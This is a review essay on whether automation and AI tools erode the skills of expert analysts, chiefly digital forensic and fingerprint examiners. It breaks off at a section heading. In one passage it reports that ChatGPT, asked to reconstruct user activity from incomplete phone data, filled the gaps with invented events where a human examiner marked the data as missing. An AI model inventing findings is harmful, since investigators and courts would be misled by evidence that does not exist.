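# Does Automation Deskill Expert Analysts?

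## What deskilling means and how it can be measured

Expert analysts interpret data. A forensic examiner works out from a seized hard drive who opened a file and when, and a gastroenterologist judges from colonoscopy video whether a fold of tissue hides a growth. In many professions, software now does part of this work. Critics claim that experts who leave the interpretation to software will, after some years, lose the ability to do it alone or to tell when the software is wrong. This loss is usually called deskilling.

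Suppose an examiner has spent five years using a program that recovers deleted messages from phones, dates them and sorts them by sender. Then a new model of phone arrives that the program can't read, and she must find the messages by hand in the raw contents of the memory chip, as she did in her first job. If she could do this five years ago and can't now because she hasn't done it since, that is deskilling. But she might also fail because she never learned the manual method properly, or because she still knows it but gives up after an hour, having grown used to getting answers in a minute. Her report would be empty in all three cases, so her supervisor couldn't tell from it why she failed.

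### Five things that go under one name

Psychologists commonly divide skill into declarative knowledge, which covers facts, rules and definitions, and procedural knowledge, which is the ability to carry out the task. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of accountants who lost their software, counts a decline in either as skill erosion. The phone examiner has declarative knowledge if she knows that a deleted message stays on the chip until something overwrites it, and procedural knowledge if she can find one and piece it together. People can lose one kind and keep the other, so a written exam might not reveal that an examiner can no longer do the work.

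Deskilling here means losing a skill through disuse. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Both terms have become common in medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on how doctors and AI systems should interact, credits both to Berzin and Topol, along with a third term, mis-skilling, which means learning a distorted version of a skill from a tool's errors. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use the same vocabulary for medical trainees in *AI as Teammate*.

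The same person can have lost some skills and never learned others. A doctor with decades of general experience, for example, may have seen a particular disease only while using a tool. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "skill erosion" to include stunted learning too. It is more useful to distinguish lost skills from those never learned, because someone who has lost a skill needs a refresher, while someone who never had it needs full training.

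Automation bias and complacency are faults in how people use a tool. Automation bias is favouring the tool's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Complacency is checking the tool too little because it has usually been right. Neither requires any loss of skill. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that removing the tool ends the bias and complacency but does not restore a lost skill. Someone with every skill intact can still do worse with a bad tool than without it. They cite reviews that put the break-even point at roughly 70% accuracy for the tool, at least under heavy workload, and note that some people kept relying on tools well below it. Over time, complacency may lead to deskilling, because an analyst who stops checking also stops practising.

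The oldest of the five senses of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman's 1974 work on the labour process. In his account, managers deliberately reorganise skilled work so that cheaper, less skilled people can do it. The job then requires less skill, but the workers who used to do it do not necessarily lose theirs. A laboratory would deskill its work in this sense if it replaced its examiners with technicians who run software, even if the examiners remained as skilled as before.

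### Which part of the work the tool takes over

"Using a tool" can mean automating very different parts of a task. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that automation can take over four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do or conclude, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the phone examiner, gathering means copying the chip's contents, analysis means turning them into dated messages, choice means concluding that the suspect wrote them, and action means issuing the report.

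Analysis and choice matter most for the deskilling claim because that is where examiners interpret the evidence. An examiner who forgets how to copy a chip by hand can still judge what a copy shows, but one who no longer knows how a program arrives at a date has little basis for disputing it. In practice, though, the stages overlap. A program sold as a viewer does some of the analysis if it displays only the messages it rates as relevant.

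### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument against leaving people to supervise automation comes from industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

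Taking over a process from automation requires skill. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the automation may now perform like a novice. He may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. And because something has probably gone wrong when he takes over, the job demands more skill than usual.

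An operator needs his knowledge of the process to devise a strategy for an unfamiliar fault, but people recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. Bainbridge adds that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom lessons cannot replace practice. She reports a worry that the first supervisors of automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have. Failing to acquire skills in the first place is now called never-skilling, a term that became current decades after she described the problem.

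An operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 or 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who suddenly takes over from a computer has to act without that picture.

The operator can't simply watch the system either. Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if the computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, no person can check those decisions by remaking them in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look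 acceptable, and the designer may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

From this Bainbridge drew her last irony: the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on human training.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own, and only some of its argument applies to expert analysts. The plant operator she describes may have seconds to respond. A fingerprint examiner can usually take another hour, so lacking an up-to-date mental picture of the situation matters much less, and Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when not rushed. The steps of her argument about knowledge and checking apply better. Checking may even be harder for analysts, because a wrong reading of a hard drive can look exactly like a right one, whereas a failing plant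 often shows obvious signs eventually.

### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have studied how much skill people lose without practice for over a century, mostly by training people, making them stop, and testing them again. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports their findings in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. They found almost no loss within a day (−0.01) and a loss of 1.40 standard deviations after more than a year. A drop that large would put an average performer below about nine in ten of his former peers.

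How the loss changes between those two points is much less certain. Tatel's breakdown by interval, which gives slightly different figures, shows a loss of 1.01 after one to seven days, only 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.27 after more than a year. The last figure is based on three results, and about half of all the results came from gaps of a week or less. Longer gaps did go with larger losses overall (a correlation of −0.51), but these data can't reliably show how much is lost by a given time.

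Skill loss also depended on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones, and a loss of 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. Both results are worrying for analysts, whose work is cognitive and depends on accuracy. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis restricted to training relevant to workplaces, also found the least decay in tasks with strong physical and minimal cognitive demands. But its average loss was only 0.38, and complex tasks, which include expert interpretation, showed only modest decay, which is somewhat reassuring.

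The largest analysis so far is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. These are the best estimates available, but they describe skills with a motor component, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. Tatel's dissertation excluded tasks like visual search, which is much closer to a radiologist's work.

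Veterans may also forget more slowly than the people in these experiments. Overlearning means practising past the point of proficiency, and a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that it had a moderate effect on retention (0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this effect, though 87% of their studies lacked the information needed to judge. An examiner with twenty years of manual casework has overlearned far more than a laboratory volunteer. Early studies of relearning also found that people regained a skill in less time than they had first needed. Tatel describes one in which the experimenter learned to type, then tested how fast he could recover the skill after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80.

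### The hypothesis that AI speeds the loss

In all those experiments, people stop doing a task entirely. An analyst with a tool still works on cases every day but no longer does all of the thinking. Macnamara and colleagues argue that this partial disuse can also erode skill, and that AI assistants may erode it faster than older automation. They reason that an AI assistant takes over more of the judgement than an autopilot does, for example, and that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Frequent use should therefore give experts less practice in the skills that fade soonest.

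They add that the expert may not notice the loss of skill. A surgeon who has not operated for two years knows she is out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant keeps succeeding and has no obvious reason to wonder how she would manage alone.

This is a hypothesis. Macnamara and colleagues call their paper a "theoretical perspective", and wrote in 2024 that they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills; the first colonoscopy studies came later. Their reasoning is plausible, but they assume that working with a tool gives little practice. A radiologist who studies every scan closely before comparing her reading with the tool's might keep or even sharpen her skill, while one who looks only where the tool has drawn a box probably won't. How people work with a tool may matter more than whether it counts as AI.

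### A test for deskilling

The quantity that matters is unaided performance: how well a person does the task with the tool switched off. Aided performance, how well person and tool do together, can rise while unaided performance falls. A single unaided score proves little, because it gives no clue to what the person could do before. A before-and-after comparison is better, but scores drift for reasons unrelated to the tool. So the test needs a comparison group of similar analysts who never used it:

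effect of tool use = (change in users' unaided performance) − (change in non-users' unaided performance)

With invented numbers for the share of cases that analysts judge correctly:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool users, tool off | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
| Non-users | 80% | 79% | −1 point |

The estimated effect is −6 − (−1) = −5 percentage points. The non-users' one-point decline estimates the effect of whatever changed for both groups, perhaps a slightly harder second test. The estimate is valid only if the users would also have declined by one point without the tool. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. It is less reasonable if analysts chose the tool themselves, because those already struggling may have been the most eager to adopt it.

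Never-skilling can't be measured as a decline, because the learner has no earlier skill to compare with. The natural design, which Macnamara and colleagues describe, is to randomly assign learners to train with or without the AI and then test everyone without it. They expect the AI group to do better during training and worse afterwards.

Even a sound estimate of −5 points would not by itself establish a loss of skill, because lower effort could also produce the drop. Analysts who have grown used to a tool may spend four minutes on a case that once took them six, and people who work faster generally make more mistakes, a trade-off Tatel warns of in experiments on skill retention. Researchers can record the time spent on each case, or reward accuracy and see whether that restores the five points. If it does, the analysts still had the skill. A recovery over the first few dozen unaided cases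 is harder to interpret, since it could mean renewed effort or quick relearning.

A change in the mix of cases could also lower analysts' scores. Suppose analysts get 95% of easy cases right and 65% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, they score 80%. If 70% of the cases are hard, they score 74%, even though their skill hasn't changed. Tools can easily cause this shift by handling the easy cases and leaving the rest to analysts. Comparing these analysts with non-users won't correct for the shift, because the non-users' mix of cases stays the same. Testing both groups on cases of equal difficulty on both occasions would correct for it.

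Asking analysts how much skill they have lost is no substitute for testing them. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* and cautioned that people may not know how far their own skills have decayed. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, the experts who have lost the most skill could be among the most confident.

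Finally, the sample has to be large. If each of the four percentages in the table came from 100 separate cases, the estimate of −5 would have a standard error of about 8 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. With 1,000 cases per percentage, the standard error would fall to about 2.6 points, and the estimate would still be barely distinguishable from chance.

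## Digital forensics and push-button tools

Nobody appears to have run that kind of test on digital forensic examiners, but examiners have argued about deskilling for some twenty years. They have mostly argued over push-button forensics, which is highly automated examination that needs little knowledge of how a device stores its data. *Challenges with Automation in Digital Forensic Investigations* (James and Gladyshev, 2013) gives the fullest version of the argument. It concludes that automation would damage expertise if it took over the experts' own analysis, but could protect expertise if police used it earlier, to decide which computers an expert should see.

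### From a seized computer to a report

An examiner first copies the drive and checks the copy by comparing its hash with the original's. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file or a whole drive, and it changes if the data change. She then works on the copy, making raw data readable, recovering deleted files and searching for possible evidence. *Reliability assessment of digital forensic investigations in the Norwegian police* (Stoykova, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) calls this stage examination. In the analysis stage, the examiner decides what the material means for the case and tests it against rival explanations. Then she writes a report, which she may have to defend in court.

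Suites such as EnCase, Forensic Toolkit (FTK) and Autopsy automate much of the work before analysis. They rebuild the folders on a drive, search for keywords and recover deleted files by looking for the byte patterns that mark where a type of file begins and ends. They also compare the hash of every file with databases of known files, so the examiner can skip the thousands that come with Windows and go straight to known abuse images. Even critics of push-button forensics accept this help, because nobody could compare the hashes by hand. For *Automation for digital forensics* (2023), Michelet, Breitinger and Horsman interviewed three experienced French practitioners, who described copying as heavily automated, analysis as a mixture of automated and manual work, and reporting as mostly manual.

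An entry in the Windows Registry illustrates the difference between displaying data and interpreting them. The Registry is a database of Windows settings and traces of activity. One part, UserAssist, records programs that a user has opened from the desktop. Windows encodes their names by shifting each letter thirteen places, so the entry for a file-wiping program called eraser.exe ends in "renfre.rkr". A block of binary data beside the name includes the number of launches and the time of the last one, counted in units of 100 nanoseconds since the start of 1601. A forensic tool converts this into a line such as "eraser.exe, opened 3 times, last opened 3 March, 14:12 UTC".

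Suppose the Berlin police phoned the suspect at 15:00 that day, and the prosecutor wants to know whether he then destroyed evidence. Berlin is an hour ahead of UTC in March, so the recorded time of 14:12 UTC means that someone opened the program at 15:12 local time, twelve minutes after the call. An examiner who took 14:12 for local time would place it 48 minutes before the call. Even with the right time zone, the computer's clock may have been wrong, someone else may have been using the suspect's account, and opening a wiping program doesn't prove that any file was wiped. A missing entry wouldn't prove that the program never ran, since UserAssist doesn't record programs started by typing a command. The examiner has to look for other traces, such as messages that the suspect sent from the same computer in the same few minutes.

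A tool that printed "the suspect wiped his files after the police called" would be interpreting the evidence for the analyst. Tools have done some of this for years. James and Gladyshev mention TraceHunter, a 2010 program that correlated and partly interpreted Registry data, regardless of how much its user knew about the Registry.

### The case for automating the preview

Ianuzzi warned in 2007 that automation might "dumb down the profession". James and Gladyshev agree that it might if experts can rely on tools for all interpretation and analysis, and courts admit the results without challenge. In 2013 they thought this situation was some way off. No tool could carry out a complicated analysis without human help, and they thought courts were unlikely to accept automatically extracted evidence that no expert had verified.

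James and Gladyshev saw a danger even in less extreme cases, though. Examiners use some basic forensic concepts, and many advanced ones, less than once a week. Someone who learned these on a short course and then relies on a tool rarely has to recall them, and the tool keeps the work looking acceptable. Training also competes with software licences for the same money, which makes the problem worse. According to James and Gladyshev, organisations commonly buy a tool, send one person on a course and have that person teach everyone else. Managers then see a product that needs no training as a way to save money.

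Their remedy is to move automation to the first-level preview, the quick look used to decide whether a computer needs a full examination. The first officer on the scene would run software built with experts' knowledge, including obscure hiding places that an ordinary investigator wouldn't think of. Police forces without experts could run the same search. Fewer computers would reach the laboratory, and those that did would all need thorough work. Experts would therefore spend less time running routine tools and more time using their deepest knowledge, which would help them retain it. They would also need more courses and have more time to take them.

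Casey, Ferraro and Nguyen had already proposed three tiers of examination to reduce backlogs in *Investigation Delayed Is Justice Denied* (2009). James and Gladyshev argue that dividing the work by phase would also preserve skill.

Earlier writers had worried more about who used the tools than about at what stage of an investigation. Eoghan Casey warned in 2006 that "too little knowledge is a dangerous thing", because inexperienced examiners who didn't review a tool's results critically would misread or miss evidence. He thought rigidly following a protocol, which he called "pseudo-automation", could do the same harm as software. David Kovar defended push-button tools in 2009. He expected them to spread anyway, because vendors wanted customers who weren't experts, clients wanted speed and the volume of evidence kept growing. In *The Value of Push Button Computer Forensics*, a discussion on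 the Forensic Focus forum, he argued that the tools and inexperienced examiners can both be valuable "when managed properly".

James and Gladyshev object that Kovar doesn't explain how to fit the tools into an investigation in a way that ensures quality, and that he considers only novices, when badly placed automation can harm experienced examiners too. The second objection makes theirs an argument about deskilling, because experienced examiners have skills to lose, which Casey's novices had not yet acquired.

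### How much their evidence supports

Much of their case rests on surveys, and the best-known figure is weak. James and Gladyshev report that only 23.3% of respondents, or seven people, verified the accuracy of examinations. Their *2010 report of digital forensic standards, processes and accuracy measurement* describes a six-day online survey with 32 replies, 28 of them from the Forensic Focus forum. The survey asked whether accuracy was "calculated", and 30 people answered. Of the seven who said yes, four meant that colleagues or a supervisor reviewed the work, two meant that they hashed the evidence, and one wrote "don't get the question". A hash can show that a copy is intact, but not that the examiner understood it, so only four of the 30 described a check on the findings. However, some of those who said no may also have had colleagues reviewing their work, since a review doesn't calculate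 anything. The survey therefore can't establish how many examiners checked their tools.

Later studies give a better but still poor picture. Stoykova and colleagues read 124 police reports on 187 devices from 21 Norwegian homicide and sexual assault cases that had led to an indictment. The reports showed no validation of the tools' results in any of the cases. Some examiners may have checked the results without recording it, but then nobody else could tell. *Current State of Validation and Testing of Digital Forensic Tools* reports that 53.6% of surveyed examiners in the United States tested every function of a multi-function tool.

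In *Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital Forensics* (2025), Bauge, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 113 practitioners and managers in Norway and the UK about how they review each other's work, using a seven-level scale. At the bottom, a reviewer checks the paperwork or the spelling. At the fourth level, a reviewer with at least the examiner's expertise judges whether the conclusions follow from the evidence described, but still reads only the report. Reviewers return to the data and repeat findings with a different tool or method only at the fifth level and above. The top level is a complete re-examination by someone new to the case. In both countries, reviewers mostly stopped at the report. Reading the report could reveal that an examiner had confused UTC with Berlin time, if it gave both times, but not that a tool had decoded the time wrongly. The British half of the sample was probably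 under 1% of the country's practitioners, so the Norwegian results deserve more weight.

However, the examiners in these surveys may have failed to check because of complacency, heavy caseloads or lax management, and may still have been able to do the work by hand. James and Gladyshev themselves describe examiners who never ran hash databases in exploitation cases because the comparisons "never find anything", a lapse of effort unrelated to overreliance on software.

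James and Gladyshev cite a 1964 medical study to support their claim that unused knowledge fades. The gains from a short, intensive course in auscultation, or diagnosing by listening through a stethoscope, had mostly gone six months later. The finding fits the wider research on skill decay and is a fair warning about week-long certification courses. But the people studied had only just learned the skill and then had little chance to practise it with feedback, so the study can't show how much a veteran forgets while using EnCase every day.

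None of their evidence compares examiners' unaided performance before and after adopting a tool, or compares tool users with non-users. Ten years later, Michelet and colleagues wrote that relying too much on tools "may decrease" investigative skill, but still offered no measurement of this.

James and Gladyshev also answer critics of automation by arguing that many investigators had little expertise to lose. In a Michigan survey they cite, only 34% of investigators had received formal training in laboratory forensics, mostly lasting two weeks or less, and 75% received five days or fewer of training a year. In the UK in 2004, barely 1,000 police officers had even basic training in handling digital evidence. Software may find evidence that people with so little training would have overlooked.

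This seems right, if incomplete, and it means a police force could produce better results after buying a push-button tool even if its few experts were getting worse. The figures are old, but the shortage of trained people lasted. According to *Systematically assessing the competence level of digital evidence handling*, a study of Norwegian first responders, only 2% of available police personnel had an education in digital forensics in 2018.

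The critics may also overestimate experts. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror found low consistency between digital forensic experts in what they observed, according to The Justice Gap, a British magazine about law. Because unaided human interpretation is fallible, a tool that replaces some of it could make results more accurate even if it made examiners less skilled.

### Where the next experts would practise

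The proposal depends on the preview sending the right computers to the experts. James and Gladyshev cite a comparison of automated triage with manual examination in a British high-tech crime unit. Triage gave comparable results in a fraction of the time when the task was finding images of child exploitation, but in complicated cases it was less reliable and often missed potential evidence. The experts are supposed to receive those complicated cases, but if the software finds nothing on a computer, the officer can't tell that anything was missed and may never send it on. A practitioner posting as code_slave, in *The Value of Push Button Computer Forensics*, asked whether the user would also be able to tell if the button had retrieved all the evidence. James and Gladyshev concede that a computer may contain evidence even when the software finds none. They propose measuring how well the tools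 perform before relying on them, which nobody had done properly as of 2013.

If the preview works, experts will have fewer computers to examine, but they won't necessarily study more or examine by hand. Laboratories with long backlogs will probably use the time saved for more cases. An expert with a difficult case can still use the push-button tools in her own suite. The proposal changes which cases she sees, but whether she interprets them herself depends on something else, such as her own habits or the laboratory's rules.

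The proposal's weakest point is training. James and Gladyshev quote an estimate that a new examiner needs one to two years of learning on the job before leading an investigation. Beginners can learn on simple cases, such as a laptop with one user and an obvious browsing history, by working out by hand what happened and comparing their answer with the tool's. If software at the scene resolves these cases, the laboratory receives only hard ones, which nobody would give to a beginner. James and Gladyshev mainly propose more education, and they expect the lighter workload to make time for it. But they also argue that people forget most of what they learn on short courses unless they practise. Bainbridge similarly worried that the next generation of plant operators would never have run the process by hand.

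The loss may be smaller than this suggests. Starting a hash comparison and waiting for it to finish teaches almost nothing, and a laboratory could keep old cases with known answers for trainees to solve without the tool. Experiments could test whether beginners learn less when a tool does the early work, and researchers have run some in other professions. The proposal needs a plan for training experts as well as for using them, and James and Gladyshev give only a first outline of how to train them.

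London's Metropolitan Police now divides some of its work much as they suggested. In *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, Steve Rick, who runs the software firm Forensic Analytics, said that the force's digital media investigators triage cases and reach conclusions quickly, which frees highly experienced analysts for complex ones. He also described a national model for stalking and harassment cases in which fairly inexperienced officers used such tools, and said that charge rates rose from about 6% to 55% or more.

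Rick's firm sells software to the force, and a charge rate doesn't measure whether officers read the evidence correctly. He also didn't say where the next generation of experienced analysts would come from. Sarah Morris, a professor of digital forensics who appeared beside him, said that recruits often leave policing after a few years for better-paid industry jobs, and that others leave because of the disturbing material. A laboratory can lose expertise this way even if no examiner forgets anything, so a decline in its unaided performance wouldn't by itself be evidence of deskilling.

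### Tools that now interpret

James and Gladyshev could treat complete reliance on tools as a distant prospect because tools in 2013 mostly turned data into readable information, and people drew the conclusions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed that. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models can sort emails and chat logs, work across languages and link names and phone numbers to payments and locations, though much of this is potential rather than established casework. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) mentions ForensicLLM, a model its makers trained further on forensic data, and research on using models as "investigative assistants" that summarise case files and analyse written evidence. Some researchers have also used models to infer an unknown author's age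 and gender from a text.

These tasks are interpretive. A summary of 40,000 messages reflects a judgement about which ones matter, and it reads just as smoothly if it omits the decisive one. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output. *Scout* (2025), which presents a language-model tool for finding evidence quickly, repeats earlier advice that people must supervise such models heavily and proofread everything they produce. This advice assumes that the supervisor could have done enough of the work herself to notice a mistake.

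In *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026) gave whole tasks to ChatGPT. They supplied copies of the working memory of 20 computers, half of them infected with malware, and asked it to analyse them as a forensic investigator would. It returned a 15-page report that flagged several harmless processes as malicious. When asked to reconstruct a user's activity from incomplete phone data, it filled the gaps with invented events, whereas a human examiner marked the data as missing.

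The test was small, and its design favoured the humans. Researchers from the investigators' own laboratory served as the human benchmark and also judged ChatGPT's answers, and the prompt for the memory test was a single basic request. The results are therefore little guide to what the best models could do by late 2026 with good tools and instructions. They do show how a model can produce something that looks like a finished examination, which was much harder to get from a push-button tool in 2013.

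Language models can also rely too much on other software. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), researchers had small open models investigate cyber threats using the output of four detection tools. When the researchers corrupted one tool, the models' accuracy fell sharply. The models regained most of the lost accuracy when a separate procedure checked the tools' output against evidence that the tools could not influence. These models were small and already old, so stronger ones may do better. The same remedy applies to human examiners. Someone who doubts a date in a report learns much more by finding an independent trace of the same event than by running the same program again.

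All of this research tests the models, so there are only opinions about what happens to the examiners who supervise them. Morris told the Science and Technology Committee of "a danger that we are becoming very reliant on tools in some areas". She said that tools don't cover every device, particularly cheaper brands, and can't keep up with software updates. The practitioners whom Michelet and colleagues interviewed similarly said that a forensic tool could have problems if an app's developers merely swapped two columns in a database. An examiner who can read the database herself can carry on working. Those practitioners also thought it difficult or impossible to automate the parts of the job that depend on expert opinion, such as connecting events and explaining them in court, though the interviews took place before the recent progress in language models.

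*Is the Push-Button Forensic Reckoning Coming?*, a blog post by the software vendor Exterro, quotes the complaint that "the art of forensics is dying". Its writer often meets investigators who say they look only at pictures, videos and chats. It is unclear whether these investigators could once do more.

Rick was warier of AI than of his own industry's older tools, and called its use in the chain of evidence "quite dangerous". He said some police forces had used it to translate Albanian, and that early work found it struggled because gangsters speak in slang. An examiner who doesn't know Albanian loses no skill by relying on AI for this, because she never could check the translation, and practice with forensic tools won't teach her to.

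### What a witness must be able to explain

James and Gladyshev's other condition was that courts admit the results unchallenged. The formal rules still work against that, though less directly than one might expect. OJJDP's *Evaluating Digital Forensic Expert Witnesses*, a guide from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office, calls repeatability the hallmark of a digital examination, meaning that a second examiner should be able to repeat the first one's work and get the same results. It also says that tools should be tested, work should be well documented, and evidence should meet the Daubert or Frye standard. Under Daubert, which federal courts use, a judge considers factors such as whether anyone has tested a method and how often it errs. Some states instead use Frye, which requires that specialists generally accept the method.

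Language models don't fit these rules well because, as one of the French practitioners pointed out, an AI tool may give similar but not identical results for the same input. Laboratories can deal with much of this problem by fixing a model's version and settings and storing its answers, as the researchers who corrupted the detection tool did. But repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two examiners who run the same faulty program on the same copy will get the same wrong date.

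English law sets no validation test that digital evidence must pass to be admitted. Bauge and colleagues explain that it relies on laboratories' internal checks, the judge's approval, cross-examination and the jury. Since 2017 the forensic regulator's codes have also required digital laboratories that work on criminal cases to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. Compliance is uneven. Rick told the committee that, as far as he knew, no police force in England and Wales had sought accreditation for analysing phone-mast records to locate a phone. Norway does not require digital laboratories to be accredited.

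Accreditation mainly covers procedures, and people disagree about how much that achieves. Rick called it "absolutely essential" because it had forced his firm to write down its methods and test them against data with known answers. Morris supported its purpose but warned that following a process doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation, and that people were confusing consistent evidence with good evidence. *Digital Evidence Regulation* (Marshall, 2022) likewise argues that the approach to validation in England and Wales may give false assurance. Morris's distinction matters for deskilling because a laboratory could still follow every procedure after its staff had forgotten why the procedures work.

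Cross-examination tests the person more directly. James and Gladyshev foresaw that a non-expert who has followed a validated tool's instructions may still have to testify, and will lose credibility if she can't explain how she reached her conclusions. The French practitioners agreed that examiners must understand how a tool works and be able to explain it in court if asked. This gives examiners a reason to keep their knowledge fresh, but only if someone asks, and lawyers seldom know enough to do so without an expert of their own.

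Rick believed the defence requests a digital expert in most cases. Morris was less confident about work on ordinary computers. She said many of the independent examiners who used to work for the defence had left because they couldn't afford accreditation, struggled to get insurance without it and earned little from legal aid. If more leave, courts will hear more evidence that nobody present can dispute, whatever the formal rules require.

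## Fingerprint and DNA examiners

Fingerprint examiners have worked with software longer than digital examiners. Companies developed automated fingerprint identification systems (AFIS) in the late 1970s, and nearly every American police agency has since bought one. An AFIS searches a database for similar prints, and a person makes the final comparison. Probabilistic genotyping software, which DNA laboratories have adopted since about 2010, does more of the interpretation, because it performs calculations that would take an analyst thousands of hours. Deskilling is therefore easier to imagine among DNA analysts, though the better experiments involve fingerprints.

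### From a partial print to a list of candidates

Suppose a burglar leaves a partial fingerprint on a window frame. An examiner first judges whether the print is clear enough to search for in a database, as Gibb and Riemen explain in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023). If the police already have a suspect whose prints are on file, she compares them with the print by eye and searches the database only if they don't match. To search, she uploads the print, turns it upright and, if she can tell which finger made it, limits the search to that finger.

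Next she marks the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, or lets the software mark them. A fully rolled print can have 40 to 100 of these points, and a partial one has fewer. The software maps the points' relative positions, searches the database for similar maps and returns a ranked list of candidates. The examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the thumbprint by eye. If she decides one came from the same finger, a second examiner usually checks her conclusion. If she finds no match, she can mark the thumbprint differently and search again.

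AAAS (2017), a review of fingerprint evidence by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains why people still make this comparison. When police take all ten of someone's prints, an AFIS can find that person's earlier record with little or no human help. Prints from crime scenes are much harder to match. In a 2010 government test, the best system ranked the right print first in only 66.7% of 1,114 searches, even with examiners marking extra features by hand. An AFIS is designed to rank prints by similarity, not to decide whether two prints came from the same finger, so some print always ranks first, even if whoever left the crime-scene print has never been fingerprinted.

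Examiners who use AFIS still get a lot of practice at comparing prints. In *Latent print comparison and examiner conclusions*, a study of casework in one laboratory, about 45% of prints were good enough to search, and 22% of the searches led to a possible identification. If an examiner compares 15 candidates per search, a hundred searches give her 1,500 comparisons, of which only about 22 end in a possible identification. That should exercise her skill, though so many rejections might also encourage her to skim.

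Skill at marking features is more likely to fade. Gibb and Riemen report that software marked features as effectively as trained examiners in a government test, and that combining the two may work best. A busy laboratory could reasonably leave the marking to the software. Its examiners would then get less practice at reading unclear prints before seeing anything to compare them with.

### Shuffling the list

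The order of the list shows the examiner which candidates the software rated most similar. Itiel Dror and colleagues tested whether this affects examiners' judgement. As part of normal casework, they gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 AFIS lists with 15 candidates each, or 55,200 comparisons. In some lists they put the matching print at or near the top, in others at or near the bottom, and they left it out of the rest.

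Stewart and Kukucka recount in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) that examiners spent longer on whichever print came first in a list. Examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the right print appeared further down. The position of the right print also affected how often they missed it, either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. The similarity scores of the matching prints made no difference.

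Looking hardest at the top candidate is usually sensible, because most AFIS searches that find the right person rank him first. Dror's shuffling made the order meaningless, but the examiners kept the habit, which is an example of automation bias. Some examiners have proposed shuffling the list and hiding the scores in ordinary casework too. That would remove the bias towards the top, but also information that is usually right.

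We can't tell from the experiment whether AFIS had eroded the examiners' skill, because it had no scores from before they began using AFIS. The results look more like misdirected attention than lost skill, because the examiners' errors depended on where the matching print appeared. Someone who could no longer compare prints would do badly regardless of its position.

Stewart and Kukucka looked for a similar effect in facial recognition, which also searches a database and returns a list of candidates. They analysed answers from 149 American adults, recruited online without regard to expertise, who saw a surveillance image of a robber beside three possible matches. The researchers randomly assigned the three candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face labelled 98 as most similar to the robber (4.21 on a seven-point scale, against 3.58 and 3.20 for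 the others). But the scores had no effect on whom they chose as the culprit. Of the 110 who chose someone, 34.5% picked the face labelled 98, 31.8% the one labelled 90 and 33.6% the one labelled 84.

So a score can change how similar two faces look without changing whom people accuse, at least among amateurs. Even the effect on similarity is uncertain, because the face labelled 98 always appeared first, which could have raised its rating, and only 21 participants passed an attention check. In a second task, participants most often misidentified whichever candidate supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. They had no professional skill to lose, so this kind of bias can occur without deskilling.

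### The Mayfield error

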